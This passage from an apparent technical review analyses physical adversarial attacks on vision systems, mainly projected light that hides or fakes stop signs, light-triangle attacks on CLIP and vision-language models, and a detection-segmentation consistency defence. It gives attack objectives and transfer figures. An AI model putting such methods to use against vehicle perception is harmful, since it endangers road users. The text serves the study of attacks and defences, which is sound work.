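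A projection on a stop sign does something similar to the 6 by 6 shuffle. It leaves the octagon in place but covers the letters and border with false edges. If older sign models rely on local shape as ResNet50 does, an intact outline would give them little protection. That would be consistent with YOLOv3 and Lisa-CNN resisting projections poorly, but not with Mask-RCNN using the silhouette.

Burgert and colleagues' comparison between shape and texture is uneven. By their own measures, a 6 by 6 shuffle removed more than 80% of the edge structure, while smoothing removed only about half of the texture. Shuffling also creates new edges where the pieces meet. The pictures showed 16 kinds of everyday object, and the researchers chose them mostly because a ResNet50 had labelled them with high confidence. The test included no detectors or road signs.

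Burgert and colleagues also found that models for ordinary photographs relied most on shape, models for medical images on colour, and models for aerial and satellite images on texture. SLAP's detectors and recognisers might therefore use different cues because they were trained on different images rather than because they perform different tasks.

### Low transfer can reflect the method

An attacker can also improve transfer without changing the models. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared more than a hundred digital attacks under the same conditions. With a basic method, image changes computed on ResNet-50 fooled that model in 99.6% of cases, the older VGG-16 in 36.5% and a vision transformer in 7.5%. A method that averages over many nearby versions of the image raised the rates to 84.6% for VGG-16 and 46.3% for the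 vision transformer, with the same limit on how far any pixel could change.

The basic method overfits by exploiting peculiarities of one model that others don't share. SLAP's random views should reduce this problem, but each projection was still optimised to fool only one model. Its cross-task rates therefore measure incidental transfer, and an attacker who planned for transfer would probably do better. The obvious approach is to lower a detector's and a recogniser's stop-sign scores together.

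### One triangle of light, three tasks

The MSLA attack in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* reuses a light pattern across tasks. It targets vision-language models, which process pictures and text together. The pattern is a triangle of coloured light described by nine numbers: two for position, one for size, three for colour and three for the angles that place its corners on a circle.

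A genetic search adjusts these numbers for each picture. It looks for a triangle that makes the model less confident in the correct label and also spreads its remaining confidence over many wrong labels. With $p(\bar t)$ for the probability of the correct label, $\epsilon$ for a tiny constant and $\mathcal{H}(p)$ for the entropy, which measures that spread, the search lowers

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\big(p(\bar t) + \epsilon\big) - \mathcal{H}(p)$$

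The attack targeted four versions of CLIP, which turns a picture and each written label into a list of numbers and picks the label whose list best matches the picture's. On 300 photographs with 80 possible labels, the simulated triangles cut accuracy from 93–98% to 11–36%.

The researchers then gave the same altered pictures to models that write captions and answer questions. GPT-4 scored the captions for consistency with the scene and the answers for correctness.

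| Model | Captions, clean | Captions, lit | Answers, clean | Answers, lit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 78.6 | 56.2 | 68 | 24 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 72.1 | 56.3 | 64 | 26 |
| OpenFlamingo | 70.2 | 41.7 | 45 | 3 |
| InstructBLIP | 76.5 | 59.4 | 68 | 15 |

This is cross-task transfer, since the search for the light pattern used no captions or questions. In one picture, the light changed the answer to a counting question from "3" to "about 100 bears". The paper takes the larger drop in answer scores as evidence that question answering is especially vulnerable, but the two scores aren't comparable because a caption, unlike most short answers, can be partly right.

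The transfer is also easier than it first appears. The researchers computed the triangles on image encoders, the components that turn pictures into numbers, and the paper's results pair each captioning model with one of those encoders. If a captioning model uses the same encoder or a closely related one, its text component starts from data that the light has already corrupted. A detector and a sign recogniser from different developers may not use the same or related encoders, and the researchers didn't test a detector.

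The simulation may overstate what light can do. Real light can't darken a surface at a fixed exposure, but the simulation draws the triangle at 50% transparency, which in ordinary blending replaces half of the original colour. A dark green triangle with RGB values of 0, 100, 0 would darken a white patch from 240, 240, 240 to 120, 170, 120.

In the physical tests, the researchers shone coloured triangles on real objects and filmed each for five to seven seconds. They measured the light's colour with the camera beforehand and started the search from that colour. EVA-CLIP and OpenCLIP failed in a larger share of frames than OpenAI's CLIP. In simulation, OpenAI's version had been the easiest to fool and EVA-CLIP the hardest, so the digital ranking predicted the physical ranking poorly.

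The only physical evidence for captioning and question answering is selected frames. Under the light, models called a backpack a vase and a computer mouse a remote control. These examples show that real light can cause such errors, but there is no success rate to show how often a triangle computed for classification also works on the other two tasks.

### Shared backbones and disagreeing outputs

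*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) shows the importance of shared components more clearly. It compared object detection with instance segmentation, a closely related task that marks the exact pixels of each object as well as naming it. The attacker had the target model's weights and made small digital changes to driving images instead of projecting light. Any pixel could change by up to 16 on the 0 to 255 scale.

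The researchers attacked each of six detectors and five segmentation models and tested each set of altered images on all eleven. The next table shows the scores for the images made to fool a Faster R-CNN detector with a ResNet-50 backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image. The scores are mean average precision, the 0-to-100 measure used for L-HAWK's defences.

| Tested on | Task | Backbone | Clean | Attacked |
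|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (the target) | Detection | ResNet-50 | 30.2 | 0.2 |
| Mask-RCNN | Segmentation | ResNet-50 | 19.8 | 1.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | Detection | Swin transformer | 31.8 | 17.0 |
| Mask2Former | Segmentation | Swin transformer | 21.0 | 9.4 |

The segmentation model with the same backbone kept only 8% of its precision, while the detector with a different backbone kept 53%. Here, changing the backbone protected a model much more than changing the task did. This supports the suspicion that SLAP's cross-task results depend partly on internal differences among its four networks.

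Transfer was uneven in this study too. Images made to fool Mask-RCNN left the ResNet-50 version of Faster R-CNN with 29% of its precision, while images made to fool that version of Faster R-CNN left Mask-RCNN with 8%. Detection and segmentation are also more alike than detection and recognition, because both tasks require searching the whole scene. Mask-RCNN also extends Faster R-CNN.

Even when an attack fooled both models, it usually fooled them differently. One model might report dozens of false motorcycles and the other only a few. Chen and colleagues turned this disagreement into a defence. If the detector reports $N_{\text{det}}$ objects, the segmentation model reports $N_{\text{seg}}$, and $m$ of them match in both place and label, their consistency score simplifies to

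$$C = \frac{2m}{N_{\text{det}} + N_{\text{seg}}}$$

If one model detects ten objects, the other detects eight, and six match, the score is 0.67. The system raises an alarm when the score falls below a chosen threshold.

For the best pairs, which shared a type of backbone, the area under the curve was 99.9%, meaning that a randomly chosen clean image scored higher than a randomly chosen attacked one 99.9% of the time. This figure doesn't measure how many attacks the system would catch at an acceptable false-alarm rate. The system processes 20 images a second, so even one false alarm per 100 images would produce one every five seconds on average.

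Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the defence. Attacking both models at once cut their precision to 0.1 and 0.4, but their outputs still disagreed. When the attacker also optimised for agreement between the outputs, the area under the curve fell to 0.95. The clean scores reported for these tests match those of a pair with different backbones, not those of the ResNet-50 pair that gave 99.9%. An attacker might find it easier to coordinate the errors of two models that process the image in the same way.

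A light attack on one sign would be harder for this defence to detect. If the segmentation model finds ten objects and the detector finds the same ones except the stop sign, the score is $18/19$, or 0.95. That is above the clean average of 0.91 in the adaptive test, so the missing sign wouldn't stand out. If the light hid the sign from both models, their outputs would match perfectly. A check on each object would catch the first case but not the second.

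In a road test, Chen and colleagues drove towards a printed adversarial stop sign. The detector missed it at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmentation model still found it, and the system recorded an alert. The pattern targeted only the detector, and the test used no projected light.

### Signs that a car remembers

An attack that succeeds in single frames, within a task or across tasks, may still not affect the car. Wang and colleagues tested printed signs on four commercial car models. They first reproduced three published attacks on research models, with success rates of 60.5% to 98.7%, which showed that the printed patterns worked on the models they were computed for. On the cars, only two of 30 combinations succeeded, far below the average transfer rate of 51.6% that the original papers had reported.

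The original paper had reported a transfer rate below 20% for one of those two successes. An attack can therefore have a strong effect on a particular car despite a low average on research models, and a high average doesn't guarantee a strong effect.

The cars' memory for signs may account for part of the gap. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for a few seconds at most, but this memory has no time limit. If a car registers a stop sign and then waits in traffic for a minute, hiding the sign during that minute has no effect. Wang and colleagues calculated that, for this reason alone, the success rates of attacks that hide signs and attacks that create fake ones can differ by more than 90 percentage points. When they included the memory, one published improvement that had seemed to add over 20 points to an attack's success rate added about one point.

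SLAP's best cross-task average was 34% of frames. Under the earlier simplification of ten independent chances, the probability that the projection would hide the sign every time is $0.34^{10}$, or about 0.002%. If a false sign appeared with the same 34% probability, the chance that it would enter the car's memory at least once is $1 - 0.66^{10}$, or about 98%.
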